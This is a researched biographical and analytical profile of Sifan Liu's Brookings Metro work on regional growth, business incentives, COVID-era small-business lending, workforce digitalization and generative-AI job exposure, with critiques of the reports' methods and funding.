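# Sifan Liu: her research at Brookings Metro on regional economies, digital work and AI

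## Who is Sifan Liu, and what was her role at Brookings?

Sifan Liu is a policy researcher and data scientist who joined the Metropolitan Policy Program of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2016 and left in or after 2021. She studied how regional economies grow, how digital technology affects jobs, and which American cities have an artificial intelligence industry. She did much of this work with Mark Muro, a senior fellow in the same program, and their joint publications run from November 2016 to October 2024. Almost everything she published at Brookings has at least one co-author, so the findings and opinions are joint except where Liu or Brookings has credited her with a particular part. She is not the Duke University statistician Sifan Liu, who works on sampling algorithms for Bayesian inference.

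### Brookings Metro and the metropolitan area

The Metropolitan Policy Program, usually called Brookings Metro, studies city and regional economies. Amy Liu (a different person from Sifan Liu) co-founded it in 1996 and directed it until July 2022, according to her Brookings biography. The program's stated mission is to work with local leaders and turn research into policies that can spread nationally, so its staff publish reports for a general policy audience and also take on projects with particular cities.

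Louisville, Kentucky, is an example of the second. The city-county government and Microsoft had set up a future-of-work initiative there, and Brookings Metro joined it to compare Louisville's readiness for AI with that of 16 peer regions in the Midwest and Southeast. Liu's colleagues Alan Berube and Max Bouchet wrote the study. They found that Louisville trailed most of its peers in AI research, talent and startups but had a solid base of data-related work in health care and business services. They recommended that local leaders build on that base.

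Companies, foundations and regional business groups help pay for the program's research. In the acknowledgements to Muro and Liu's 2021 report on AI and cities, Brookings (2021) thanks funders including Google, Microsoft and the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership, a group of chief executives. The report also describes Microsoft as a partner in the Louisville initiative and the Indiana group as the organizer of a data-science strategy for Indianapolis, and Muro and Liu offer both places as examples for other cities. Brookings discloses the funding and states that the conclusions are the authors' alone. This is ordinary practice for a think tank, but the funding is still relevant when reading the case studies.

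A metropolitan area, or metro area, is a city and the surrounding places economically tied to it, treated as one regional economy. The federal Office of Management and Budget draws the boundaries used in US statistics. It starts with an urban core of at least 50,000 people and the county or counties that contain it, then adds neighboring counties with strong commuting ties to the center. A neighboring county usually qualifies if at least a quarter of its working residents commute to the central counties, or if residents of the central counties fill at least a quarter of its jobs.

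City limits would be a poor substitute for metro areas, because many people who work in a city live outside it, and a software company can sit in a suburb and hire from the whole region. The official metro boundaries have oddities too. They separate San Francisco from San Jose, but Muro and Liu combined the two as the "Bay Area" when they sorted the country's 384 metro areas by AI activity.

### What a senior research analyst does

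Brookings' *Experts and Staff* lists several research ranks at Brookings Metro, including senior research assistants, research analysts and fellows. Fellows generally direct a line of research and represent it in public, while assistants and analysts collect the data, run the statistics and often write parts of the text. For example, Yang You, a former senior research assistant, researched emerging technology and industrial competitiveness under Muro's direction, according to a Brookings biography. As a senior research analyst, Liu ranked between the assistants and the fellows, and she seems to have had considerable freedom in her work.

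According to her August 2023 résumé, Liu led the program's research on regional AI strategies. She extracted AI patent records from Google BigQuery, a service for searching very large databases, and classified metro areas by their AI capacity using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases. She also interviewed city leaders about what they were trying to do with AI. She also reports leading the analysis for several consulting projects with city governments and regional development organizations, for which she conducted more than 50 on-site interviews. She presented findings at ten or more events and webinars, and moderated a panel on regional policy toward entrepreneurs at an event held by the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship.

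Brookings, her former employer, describes Liu's work much as her résumé does. Its staff page credits her with having led analytical work on the effect of COVID-19 on small business owners, the role of fast-growing startups in regional prosperity, the local value of government incentives to attract business, and the effect of digitalization (the spread of digital technology into jobs, businesses and daily life) on the labor market. She also co-authored an edition of the Global Metro Monitor, a Brookings comparison of metropolitan economies around the world. Both accounts suggest that she ran the analysis on a number of projects, but they don't show who decided what the reports should recommend.

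Liu specialized in working with geographic data. RStudio, which made software for the statistical programming language R, listed her in its directory of trainers and described her day-to-day work as policy research with spatial analysis and other data science tools. Spatial analysis means statistics on data attached to places. A typical early step is to convert street addresses to coordinates and match them to the county or metro area that contains them. Every count of companies or jobs by metro area depends on some version of this step, and mistakes in it assign companies or jobs to the wrong area.

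Liu also taught these methods. She co-chaired the Brookings Data Network and organized workshops and presentations on data tools for social science researchers. RStudio listed her teaching languages as Chinese and English.

### Education and career

Liu studied economics at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2010 to 2014 and earned a bachelor of science. She then completed a master of public policy at Georgetown University in Washington in May 2016. Brookings hired her that October. She lists only one title on her résumé for her entire time there, senior research analyst, so it is unclear whether she started at that rank or was promoted to it.

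By her account, Liu left her job at Brookings in March 2021 and started the same month as a data scientist at Techstars, which invests in young startups and trains their founders. She worked on a model to identify promising investments from transaction data, and proposed investment strategies based on it for a new $150 million fund. She also automated the matching of addresses to places, which she estimates saved 80 hours of labor a quarter. Liu built a language-processing model to extract each person's function and seniority from 5 million work-history records of startup employees, and used the results to study how a startup's departments grow as the company does.

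From October 2022 to May 2023, she was an investment product analyst at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Her work was mostly measurement. She studied which credit programs brought the best return, how to test a machine learning model in the field before relying on it, and how to track returns across 20,000 channels in real time.

She then became a research consultant for Index Ventures, a venture capital firm. She set up the data processing for a study of more than 400,000 career profiles of founders and employees, and built a chatbot to answer readers' questions about the findings. The chatbot ran on a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, and used semantic search, which looks for passages close in meaning to a question even when the words differ.

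Liu's jobs at Techstars and Index Ventures were far from city policy, but their subject matter overlapped with her work at Brookings. She had studied fast-growing startups there as a source of regional prosperity, and in these later jobs she studied the people who work in them.

Her own account of her career ends in August 2023 and lists her Index Ventures work as current. A Brookings report published with her name on it in October 2024 lists her former Brookings post but no new employer.

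### Mark Muro and the joint publications

Muro earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1982 and a master's in American studies at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Brookings. He was a staff reporter at *The Boston Globe* and an editorial writer at *The Arizona Daily Star* before he moved into policy research. He was also a senior policy analyst at the Morrison Institute, a public policy center at Arizona State University. At Brookings Metro he writes about technology and place, in particular the widening gap between a few "superstar" cities and the places left behind. He has argued for what he calls "place-based industrial strategy", in which the federal government deliberately supports new centers of innovation away from the established ones.

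Liu had been at Brookings for less than two months when she and Muro published their first pieces together. *Why Trump's factory job promises won't pan out—in one chart* appeared on November 21, 2016, and *Another Clinton-Trump divide: High-output America vs low-output America* eight days later. In the second, Muro wrote that he and Liu had noticed a pattern in the county results while working through questions about the presidential election from Jim Tankersley, a reporter at *The Washington Post*. They reported that the fewer than 500 counties Hillary Clinton carried had produced 64 percent of US economic output in 2015, while Donald Trump's more than 2,600 counties had produced the other 36 percent. This was a small analysis that joined two tables by county, and much of their later research also examines where a national trend is happening.

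The record of their shorter articles is incomplete after that. Muro mentioned the finding again, along with Liu, in a post on carbon emissions and the same election, Brookings' *Another Clinton-Trump divide?* (2016), but that doesn't establish that she co-wrote the post. The evidence is stronger for an analysis of technology jobs, which CityLab's *For Most Cities, the Tech Boom Is a Bust* credits to Muro and Liu. The analysis, new at the time, found that high-tech jobs remained concentrated in a few metro areas. It is probably Brookings' *Tech in metros*, which makes the same argument and first ran in the online magazine TechCrunch. A later update, Brookings' *Tech is still concentrating in the Bay Area*, dates the program's previous look at the subject to March 2017.

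Their authorship of four longer reports is certain:

- November 2017: *Digitalization and the American workforce*, by Muro, Liu, Jacob Whiton and Siddharth Kulkarni.
- September 2021: *The geography of AI*, by Muro and Liu.
- July 20, 2023: *Building AI cities*, by Muro, Julian Jacobs and Liu.
- October 10, 2024: *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, by Molly Kinder, Xavier de Souza Briggs, Muro and Liu. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, code or other content.

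### When she left Brookings

Liu gives March 2021 as the date she left Brookings, but Brookings still presented her as a staff member six months later. On September 8, 2021, she and Muro discussed *The geography of AI* on TechTank, a podcast from Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation. The episode page, *Which U.S. cities are poised for AI growth?* (2021), lists her as "Senior Research Analyst in the Brookings Metro program" and does not mention a departure.

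The label "former" doesn't show which departure date is right. Brookings uses it on her staff page, without a date, and on the 2023 and 2024 reports, which came out well after either possible date. The 2023 report does confirm that she had left by then, because its acknowledgements thank her among "external colleagues" even though she is one of its three authors.

The timing of the report she discussed on the podcast may partly explain the discrepancy. Liu lists the AI research among her Brookings duties, so if her dates are right, she had done at least part of it by March 2021. The report was finished later, since its endnotes cite a National Science Foundation news release of July 29, 2021, and a web page accessed on August 23. A podcast producer in another part of Brookings could have used the title she held when she did the work. She may also have kept some tie to the program while she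 worked at Techstars, which a résumé could leave out.

March 2021 is the more likely end date for Liu's staff job. The date comes from Liu herself and matches the start of her next position, whereas the podcast page has only a one-line introduction. If she is right, only the 2017 report among the four appeared while she was on the staff. *The geography of AI* came out about six months after she left, and *Building AI cities* came out while she was working for Index Ventures. If the podcast page is right instead, *The geography of AI* also appeared while she was on the staff, and the other dates don't change.

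## What did she study about regional growth and small businesses?

Liu did most of her research on regional growth and small businesses with Joseph Parilla, a fellow at Brookings Metro. In 2018 the two published a study of business subsidies in four American cities and helped write a ranking of the world's 300 largest metropolitan economies.

### The Global Metro Monitor

In *Global Metro Monitor 2018*, Max Bouchet, Liu, Parilla and Nader Kabbani (2018) measured how the world's largest metro economies grew between 2014 and 2016. The report was the fifth edition of the series, according to a Brookings press release, *The world's 300 largest cities concentrated and accelerated recent global growth* (2018).

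The researchers picked the 300 metros with the highest GDP, using GDP and employment figures from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. China had 103 of the 300, up from fewer than 50 in the 2014 edition. In Brookings' *Meet the five urban Chinas*, an article that colleagues credit to her, Liu attributed the increase to fast growth and to a revised estimate of Chinese consumers' purchasing power that raised China's measured GDP.

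The ranking uses an index of GDP per person and jobs. Bouchet, Liu and Parilla measured both the percentage change and the absolute change in each, then converted these to standardized scores, which put different quantities on one scale, usually by measuring how far each case is from the average. The 2014 edition, Brookings' *Global Metro Monitor*, used only growth rates, so a metro's ranks in the two editions aren't directly comparable.

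Counting absolute changes affects the rankings. Fuzhou, in China, had faster percentage growth than San Jose in both jobs (6.0 against 3.4 percent) and GDP per person (7.8 against 7.5 percent), but San Jose ranked second and Fuzhou eighth. A smaller percentage increase can be a larger absolute gain if the starting figure is higher. San Francisco's GDP per person was about $101,000, so growth of 4.1 percent was worth roughly $4,000. Delhi's was $18,600, so its faster growth of 6.6 percent was worth only about $1,200. The index therefore gives some advantage to metros that are already rich or large.

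Bouchet and colleagues also counted "pockets of growth", metros that outgrew their region in both jobs and GDP per person. The regions were large parts of the world, such as North America or Latin America, with China counted separately. In Pretoria, South Africa, jobs grew 7.6 percent and GDP per person grew 3.5 percent, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa's fastest growing metro economy is not Joburg anymore* (2018). The figures for the Middle East and Africa were 2.2 and 0.8 percent a year, so Pretoria qualifies. Johannesburg does not, because its GDP per person fell.

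Of the 300 metros, 51 percent were pockets of growth. Together the 300 produced nearly half of world output but accounted for 67 percent of world GDP growth and 36 percent of job growth. Of the 60 best performers, 80 percent were in emerging economies. These shares probably slightly overstate how well big cities did, because the researchers chose the sample by GDP in 2016, at the end of the period, and a metro that had just grown quickly was more likely to be included.

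### Growth, wealth and quality of life

Bouchet and colleagues warned that their ranking doesn't show which metros are the most competitive, wealthy or livable, because a poor city can grow quickly from a low base while a rich one stays rich without growing. Delhi, for example, ranked sixth even though the air monitor at the US embassy there registered record pollution in November 2017.

In top-ranked Dublin, GDP per person grew 21.2 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The World's 10 Best Metro Economies* (2018), but job growth of 2.5 percent tied for the slowest in the top ten. Brookings' *The world's ten best performing metropolitan economies* (2018) attributes the GDP figure to a strong economy combined with accounting oddities. Many multinational companies have their legal home in Dublin for tax reasons but don't produce anything there. When some of them increased their contract manufacturing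 abroad, that production counted as exports from Dublin, so part of the growth behind the city's ranking happened elsewhere.

Liu and Parilla used the same data to ask whether big cities were leaving other places behind, a common worry in the United States at the time. The answer depends on the measure, but Liu and Parilla (2018) found in *Are large global cities pulling away from their surrounding regions* that large metros gained jobs faster than the smaller cities and rural areas around them in every part of the world from 2000 to 2016. In China, employment rose 88 percent in the large metros and fell 12 percent elsewhere, partly because workers migrated to the cities.

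Large metros were pulling ahead in jobs, but outside China and Western Europe, GDP per person grew as fast or faster in smaller places. Liu and Parilla suggested that jobs and people had concentrated in big cities faster than output rose there, which reduced the gain per person. Large metros still had higher GDP per person, by 46 percent in North America and nearly 500 percent in China.

Liu's article on China goes below the national average in a similar way. She sorted the 103 Chinese metros into five types by size, industry and growth pattern, and averaged their ranks within China on the growth index:

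| Type | Metros | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Giants (Beijing and Shanghai) | 2 | 26 |
| Anchor cities, with output of at least $200 billion | 14 | 18 |
| Service cities | 24 | 48 |
| Industry cities | 57 | 58 |
| Northeastern "Rust Belt" | 6 | 94 |

The northeastern cities had depended on coal, steel and state-owned manufacturers that couldn't compete as markets opened. Results differed even within the prosperous Pearl River Delta, where Shenzhen and Guangzhou did well from technology and online trade, while Dongguan and Foshan struggled to move beyond low-cost manufacturing and lost ground to cheaper cities nearby.

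Brookings also publishes the *Metro Monitor*, a separate series from the *Global Metro Monitor*. It covers only US metro areas and tracks prosperity and inclusion as well as growth. In *Uneven Geographic Performance Defines This Economic Boom*, Brasuell (2018) credits the article announcing its 2018 edition to Chad Shearer, Isha Shah, Alec Friedhoff and Alan Berube, but not to Liu.

### Who gets economic development incentives

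State and local governments in the United States spend an estimated $45 billion to $90 billion a year on incentives, which are direct financial benefits meant to persuade a particular company to open, expand or stay. The usual justification is that the investment wouldn't happen otherwise, but many economists doubt this. The subject was in the news in early 2018 because cities were offering Amazon very large packages to win its second headquarters.

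In *Examining the Local Value of Economic Development Incentives*, Parilla and Liu (2018) asked whether incentives go to the kinds of companies and places that would spread opportunity. They collected records of individual deals from 2012 to 2016 in Cincinnati, Indianapolis, Salt Lake County and San Diego, and compared the industries and neighborhoods that received incentives with the local economy as a whole. In their results, "advanced industries" are those that rely heavily on research and technical workers.

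Each cell below shows the figure for incentive recipients, then the overall figure. For advanced industries, it shows their share of incentives, then their share of output.

| Measure | Cincinnati | Indianapolis | Salt Lake | San Diego | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industries | 21.7% / 15.0% | 52.6% / 24.7% | 22.2% / 18.1% | 64.1% / 21.2% | 33.1% / 20.2% |
| Exports as a share of output | 12.8% / 10.0% | 23.4% / 16.0% | 23.9% / 10.5% | 28.7% / 12.2% | 24.8% / 11.0% |
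| Average yearly earnings | $76,059 / $66,341 | $95,365 / $63,260 | $104,788 / $63,395 | $98,375 / $67,271 | $86,501 / $68,924 |
| Black and Hispanic share of workers | 12.2% / 16.3% | 14.5% / 19.0% | 10.1% / 13.1% | 29.8% / 35.9% | 13.5% / 25.3% |
| Neighborhood poverty rate | 29.9% / 18.3% | 20.8% / 21.1% | 17.7% / 12.4% | 17.8% / 14.5% | 23.9% / 15.6% |

On the first three measures, the incentives went roughly where Parilla and Liu thought they should. The favored industries were more advanced, exported more and paid about 25 percent more than the average. But Black and Hispanic workers held fewer of the jobs in those industries, and little of the incentive money went to job training. Cincinnati and Salt Lake clearly directed incentives to poorer neighborhoods, while Indianapolis did not.

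In the four cities combined, the Black and Hispanic share of workers is almost 12 percentage points lower in the favored industries, yet no single city has a gap much above 6 points. Some of the difference must come from how Parilla and Liu weighted the cities, so the individual city figures are the better guide to the size of the problem.

Parilla and Liu advised governments to tie incentives to stated local goals, publish the deals and evaluate the results. They also recommended reserving incentives for companies that broaden opportunity, for example by exporting or training workers, and not paying companies to move from one part of a region to another.

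They also acknowledged that they had not fully analyzed the economic impact. Their data show where the money went, but not whether a company would have invested without it. The pay and workforce figures describe whole industries, so a company that received an incentive could pay much less than its industry's average. The data therefore don't show that the incentives produced the 25 percent pay advantage.

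### Startups as a measure of local technology

Liu's Brookings staff page credits her with leading analysis of fast-growing startups and regional prosperity. The closest match to that description is Brookings' *How startups help cities measure their economic development frontier*, which Great River Energy, an electricity cooperative, reposted in October 2019. It is probably at least partly her work.

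The researchers asked how a city can tell which new technologies its companies are good at. Official industry statistics come out late and use old categories, and patent classes are hard for policymakers to interpret. Both tend to miss fields such as cybersecurity and AI. The researchers instead used Crunchbase, an online database of technology companies whose users label each company with the technologies and markets it works in. They found 27,415 private US companies that were less than about ten years old and had received an investment in the previous five years.

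They then worked out which technologies each metro area had an "advantage" in. A metro needed at least four young companies in a category, and the category had to make up a larger share of its startups than of startups nationally. A metro with 10 percent of its startups working on cybersecurity, against 5 percent nationwide, would pass the second test. Of 421 metro areas, 322 had no advantage in any category. The other 99 received a score on the Startup Complexity Index, which is higher for metros with advantages in many categories and in categories that few other metros share.

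San Francisco had an advantage in 288 categories, while Louisville, Syracuse and Jacksonville each had an advantage in just one, software, which was the most common category. San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles, San Jose and Boston together had more than half the companies. Even college towns with a reputation for startups, such as Madison and Ann Arbor, scored far below those five.

Metros with higher scores also had higher wages, household incomes and output per job. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether complex startups make a place prosperous, and the cause could easily run the other way, since rich cities attract investors. Crunchbase is also incomplete because it depends on contributions from users. The four-company minimum further favors large metros, since a small city with two excellent robotics companies would get no credit for them. The exploratory brief offered little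 direct advice beyond suggesting that local leaders could use such data to choose which technologies to support.

### Small businesses during COVID-19

When the pandemic closed much of the economy in 2020, Liu and Parilla looked at which business owners were most exposed. Llamas, Frazee-Bench and colleagues (2020) credit the two with Brookings' *Businesses owned by women and minorities have grown* and reuse its data in a fact sheet on minority-owned businesses.

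Liu and Parilla compared each group's share of business owners with its share of the population. People of color were about 40 percent of the population but 20 percent of owners of businesses with employees, which gives a "disparity ratio" of 50 percent. For women the ratio was 65 percent. The brief mistakenly gives the increase needed to close the gap for people of color as 50 percent more businesses, but going from 20 to 40 percent of owners would mean twice as many.

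About 60 percent of white-owned businesses that existed in 2002 survived through the previous recession to 2011, compared with 49 percent of Black-owned ones. Yet businesses owned by women and minorities added 1.8 million jobs from 2007 to 2012, while those owned by white men lost 800,000. Liu and Parilla explained this partly by industry. The recession did the most damage in construction and manufacturing, where white men own many of the businesses, and health care and food services led the recovery. COVID-19 hit food services, retail and hotels first, which put many women and minority owners at a disadvantage.

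They also expected trouble with the main federal relief program, the Paycheck Protection Program. It offered small businesses forgivable loans to cover payroll but relied on banks to deliver them, and banks tended to serve existing customers first. Later that year the government released data on some 5 million loans, which made it possible to check their prediction.

Brookings' *New data shows small businesses in communities of color had unequal access* reports that loans to businesses with employees took an average of 31 days to arrive in majority-Black ZIP codes, a week longer than in majority-white ones. For businesses without employees, the gap was nearly three weeks. In Washington, D.C., small businesses in majority-Black neighborhoods waited 37 days, ten days longer than those in majority-white neighborhoods.

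DCist's *Businesses In D.C.'s Majority Black Neighborhoods Waited 10 Days Longer* (2020) names Liu as the author and quotes her as saying the delay mattered because businesses in those neighborhoods tended to have less cash to live on. She cited JPMorgan Chase Institute research, which found that in at least 90 percent of majority-Black and majority-Latino neighborhoods, most small businesses had less than three weeks of cash. DCist reported that nearly all businesses in such neighborhoods had this little cash, which is a much stronger claim.

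Some of the delay came from the program's rules. Self-employed people couldn't apply until April 10, and online lenders couldn't issue loans until April 14, two days before the first round of money ran out. In majority-Black neighborhoods, online lenders made nearly 80 percent of the loans to businesses without employees. To get that figure, the researchers had to identify the lender behind each loan, because some online companies lend through a partner bank. A loan arranged through PayPal, for example, appeared in the data under WebBank.

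The main weakness is that the data rarely recorded an owner's race. The analysis compares neighborhoods, so a white owner in a majority-Black ZIP code counts toward that neighborhood's average. The records give approval dates but not application dates, so they can't show whether a business applied late or its lender kept it waiting. Businesses that never got a loan don't appear. The delay is well documented, but these data alone can't show how much of it was due to discrimination. The researchers wanted a third round of loans to reach businesses more evenly, along with targeted help for those in underserved neighborhoods.

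In *From relief to recovery*, a later report funded by the Kresge Foundation, Parilla and Liu examined what local leaders could do. The small-business closure rate had been 36 percent in majority-minority neighborhoods and 22 percent in majority-white ones. They attributed part of the gap to the concentration of restaurants, shops and other hard-hit businesses in majority-minority neighborhoods, so faster loans alone would probably not have eliminated it.

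## How did her reports measure the effect of digital technology and AI on jobs?

Liu co-wrote national studies of technology and work published in 2017 and 2024. Both use the same federal database to score each occupation rather than count jobs lost to technology. The 2017 score shows how much computer work a job requires, while the 2024 score estimates how much of a job generative AI could speed up.

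### The digital score

O*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor, describes the skills, knowledge and tasks of hundreds of occupations, largely from surveys of people who work in them. For *Digitalization and the American workforce*, Muro and colleagues chose two of its measures: knowledge of computers and electronics, and interaction with computers on the job.

O*NET rates each by level, from 0 to 7, and by importance, from 1 to 5. Muro and colleagues converted the ratings to a common scale and weighted them equally to get a digital score of up to 100. O*NET's usual conversion subtracts the lowest possible rating, divides by the range and multiplies by 100, so a level of 5 becomes 71 and an importance of 3 becomes 50, for an average of about 61.

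Occupations scoring above 60 counted as high-digital, those scoring from 33 to 60 as medium-digital, and those below 33 as low-digital. The researchers based these cutoffs on the meaning of O*NET's ratings rather than on the average score. A score of 60 corresponds roughly to a level rating of 5 and an importance rating of 3, and a score of 33 to a level rating of 3 and an importance rating of 2.

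The list of scores that Muro and colleagues published with the report includes these occupations:

| Occupation | 2002 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers, applications | 97 | 94 |
| Customer service representatives | 25 | 61 |
| Registered nurses | 38 | 55 |
| Tool and die makers | 3 | 51 |
| Construction laborers | 2 | 17 |
| Personal care aides | 16 | 14 |

High-digital occupations grew from 4.8 percent of employment in 2002 to 23 percent in 2016, while low-digital ones fell from 55.7 to 29.5 percent. The size of the change depends heavily on the cutoff score. In 2016, customer service representatives and general managers scored 61, secretaries 62, and accountants 63. These are all large occupations, and a cutoff of 65 would have put them in the medium group.

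The employment-weighted average score is less sensitive to this problem. It rose from 25.9 to 40.8, and 14.6 of those 14.9 points came from existing occupations becoming more digital. Growth in the number of programmers and other highly digital workers contributed very little.

The dates are approximate, since O*NET doesn't survey every occupation each year. The "2002" scores come from surveys between 2002 and 2004, and the "2016" scores from surveys between 2009 and 2016. The researchers compared only the 545 occupations with data from both periods, which made up about 91 percent of US employment.

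### Pay and places

Average pay in 2016 was $72,896 in high-digital occupations, $48,274 in medium-digital ones and $30,393 in low-digital ones. Education explains some of this, so Muro and colleagues also compared occupations that require the same level of education. Each extra point on the digital score went with $293 more in annual pay in 2016, up from $166 in 2002 after adjusting for inflation. A ten-point difference would therefore go with about $2,930 a year. (Their table for 2016 labels the variable as the 2002 score, probably a copying error.)

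The comparison accounts only for education, and occupations differ in many other ways that affect pay, so it doesn't show that a worker who learned more software would earn the extra money.

The link between digital scores and wages was even weaker across metro areas. San Jose had the highest average score, 47, and some of the highest wages, while Las Vegas and Bakersfield had the lowest, 36, and much lower wages. But once the researchers accounted for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, the digital score no longer had any statistical relationship with metro wages. They report this only in an endnote, although it is important for a city deciding whether to invest in digital training or in education more broadly.

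The researchers scored each metro area by multiplying each occupation's national score by its share of local employment and adding up the results. If 20 percent of a metro's workers were software developers, 50 percent were nurses and 30 percent were construction laborers, its score would be 0.20 × 94 + 0.50 × 55 + 0.30 × 17, or 51.4. A metro with 10 percent developers, 50 percent nurses and 40 percent laborers would score 43.7.

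This method can detect differences between places only in their mix of occupations. A nurse is scored 55 everywhere, even if hospitals in one city have computerized far more of the work than hospitals in another. Muro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because O*NET publishes national averages rather than individual survey responses. The gap is serious because nearly all of the national increase came from changes within occupations, and the method assumes those changes were the same everywhere.

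It also complicates one of the report's main regional findings, that metros with low average scores were catching up. Nationally, occupations that started in the low group gained 22 points on average, those in the medium group gained 12, and those in the high group lost 2. A metro with many low-digital jobs would therefore catch up in average score even if its own employers had changed nothing.

Over the same period, the gap between metros in their share of high-digital jobs widened. San Jose, Washington and Austin each gained more than 20 percentage points, while Stockton, Youngstown and McAllen gained about 10. By 2016 the share ranged from nearly 38 percent in San Jose to 14.6 percent in Stockton.

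The state scores run from 41 in Nevada to 51 in the District of Columbia, but the national average is 40.8. A national average can't be lower than every state's, so the state scores must come from a different calculation than the national average.

The researchers recommended training more technology workers, teaching basic workplace software to people without college degrees, and developing human skills that computers lack. They were also mildly reassured that highly digital jobs looked safer from automation. By the consulting firm McKinsey's estimates, machines could take over nearly 60 percent of the tasks in low-digital occupations but only about 30 percent in high-digital ones, though generative AI soon made this look much less reassuring.

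### Rating tasks for exposure to AI

In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder and colleagues used task ratings from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had developed the method with O*NET's list of 19,265 tasks. They asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result, and sorted the answers into three groups:

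- **Not exposed:** the model would save little time or make the work worse.
- **Directly exposed:** a tool like ChatGPT could halve the time by itself.
- **Exposed with added software:** the model could halve the time only if someone built further tools around it.

The researchers rated many tasks and activities themselves and hired annotators who had experience reviewing AI output. They then gave GPT-4 similar instructions and had it rate the tasks too.

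An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up in this way, but the share depends on how tasks that need added software count. Eloundou and colleagues calculated a low, a midrange and a high version. The midrange measure, which Kinder and colleagues used, counts each of those tasks as half a task. For a job with ten equally important tasks, the calculation looks like this:

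| Rating | Tasks | Low | Midrange | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exposed with added software | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not exposed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **10** | **30%** | **50%** | **70%** |

In practice, tasks that O*NET considers core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

A job in which all ten tasks needed added software would have a midrange score of 50 percent, even though ChatGPT alone couldn't halve the time for any of them. So the score isn't necessarily the share of tasks that AI could speed up. It also doesn't measure the working time saved. If five of ten equally long tasks took half as long, the total saving would be 25 percent.

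The ratings are also rather subjective. On the midrange measure, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 66 percent of the time, though their scores were closer when averaged by occupation. The human raters knew language models well but often didn't know the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people who do the work would judge it better.

### What the 2024 report found

Kinder and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed to AI, and about 85 percent were in occupations with at least a tenth exposed. Exposure was high in computing, business and finance, engineering, and office support, and low in manual work. Elementary school teachers and registered nurses were in between, with about a third of their tasks exposed. A nurse might use AI to update records or evaluate test results but would still have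 to insert an IV by hand.

The 30 percent figure is higher than the 19 percent that Eloundou and colleagues reported for the same threshold. Kinder and colleagues don't explain why. GPT-4 gave somewhat higher midrange ratings than people did, which may account for part of the difference, and OpenAI may have supplied newer data.

Assumptions about software matter even more. In the later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, 1.8 percent of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. That share rises to just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included. The 30 percent figure is best read as one estimate within a very wide range.

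Kinder and colleagues also found that 36 percent of women were in highly exposed occupations, compared with 25 percent of men. Women hold most of the nearly 19 million office support jobs, and many others work in white-collar occupations that require a degree. The researchers were especially concerned about bookkeepers, payroll clerks and legal secretaries because, judging by the data, AI could do many of their tasks without human oversight. These jobs have long given women without a college degree stable work at decent pay.

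The digital score would not have identified this group. Registered nurses and general office clerks both scored 55 in 2016, because their jobs required about the same amount of computer knowledge and use. But only about a third of a nurse's tasks were exposed to AI, while office support was among the most exposed fields. The digital score is based on workers' reports about their current jobs, while exposure is based on outside raters' estimates of what a technology could do. A worker with a high digital score may have valuable skills, a job that AI can now largely do, or both.

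The 2024 report does not break down its results by metro area. Brookings later published maps of regional exposure, but Liu's authorship of the 2024 report is not evidence that she worked on them.

Kinder and colleagues list several limitations, some of which would make the headline figure too high and others too low. Legal risk, privacy and customers' preferences can stop employers from using a tool that works. But a list of tasks can miss a threat to the whole occupation. Fashion models look safe because AI can't put on clothes and pose, but a retailer could generate pictures of models instead of hiring them. The ratings also leave out changes in job quality and any new occupations that AI creates.

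The biggest limitation of the ratings now is their age, since they describe GPT-4 and later models far surpass it. Kinder and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tried to project what future models could do. Many tasks that once needed added software, or seemed out of reach, would probably be rated differently today.

### Advice and funding

Kinder and colleagues made recommendations for employers, worker organizations and government, drawing partly on a workshop with more than 30 experts.

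They wanted employers to involve workers in choosing and introducing AI, share the gains from higher productivity, and help people whose jobs disappear. There was no accepted standard for doing this, so they suggested that companies test voluntary standards that could later inform regulation.

The researchers described a "great mismatch" between exposure to AI and union membership. Hollywood writers had won limits on AI through a strike in 2023, but unions represented only 1 percent of workers in finance, one of the most exposed industries. The researchers suggested trying other ways to give workers a say, such as California's Fast Food Council, where worker and employer representatives set standards for the whole industry. Governments could also require worker involvement as a condition of grants and contracts.

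Their policy advice was the least developed, and they acknowledged that it wasn't yet clear what government should do. Their most concrete proposal was that public agencies set an example in their own use of AI. Government employs about 24 million people in the United States, nearly a third of them union members, so it would be a practical place to test ways of giving workers a say.

The report discloses funding from Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. It also thanks Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, a co-author of *GPTs are GPTs*, for providing data and advice. Three of the four funders sell AI products or the chips that run them, and OpenAI was estimating the usefulness of its own kind of product. These companies benefit when people believe AI can do a lot of work. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong, and the report is quite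 critical of companies rushing to adopt AI.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The most direct test so far uses the same OpenAI ratings. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by midrange exposure and followed employment through June 2026 in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown about 4 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with about 6 percent overall.

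Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, the more exposed group had 89 at the end and the other had 110, a gap of about 19 percent. The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

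The size of the gap suggests that the exposure ranking measures something real. It doesn't validate the 30 percent figure, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied only on the order of the occupations, not on the claim that AI could speed up half the tasks in a particular job.

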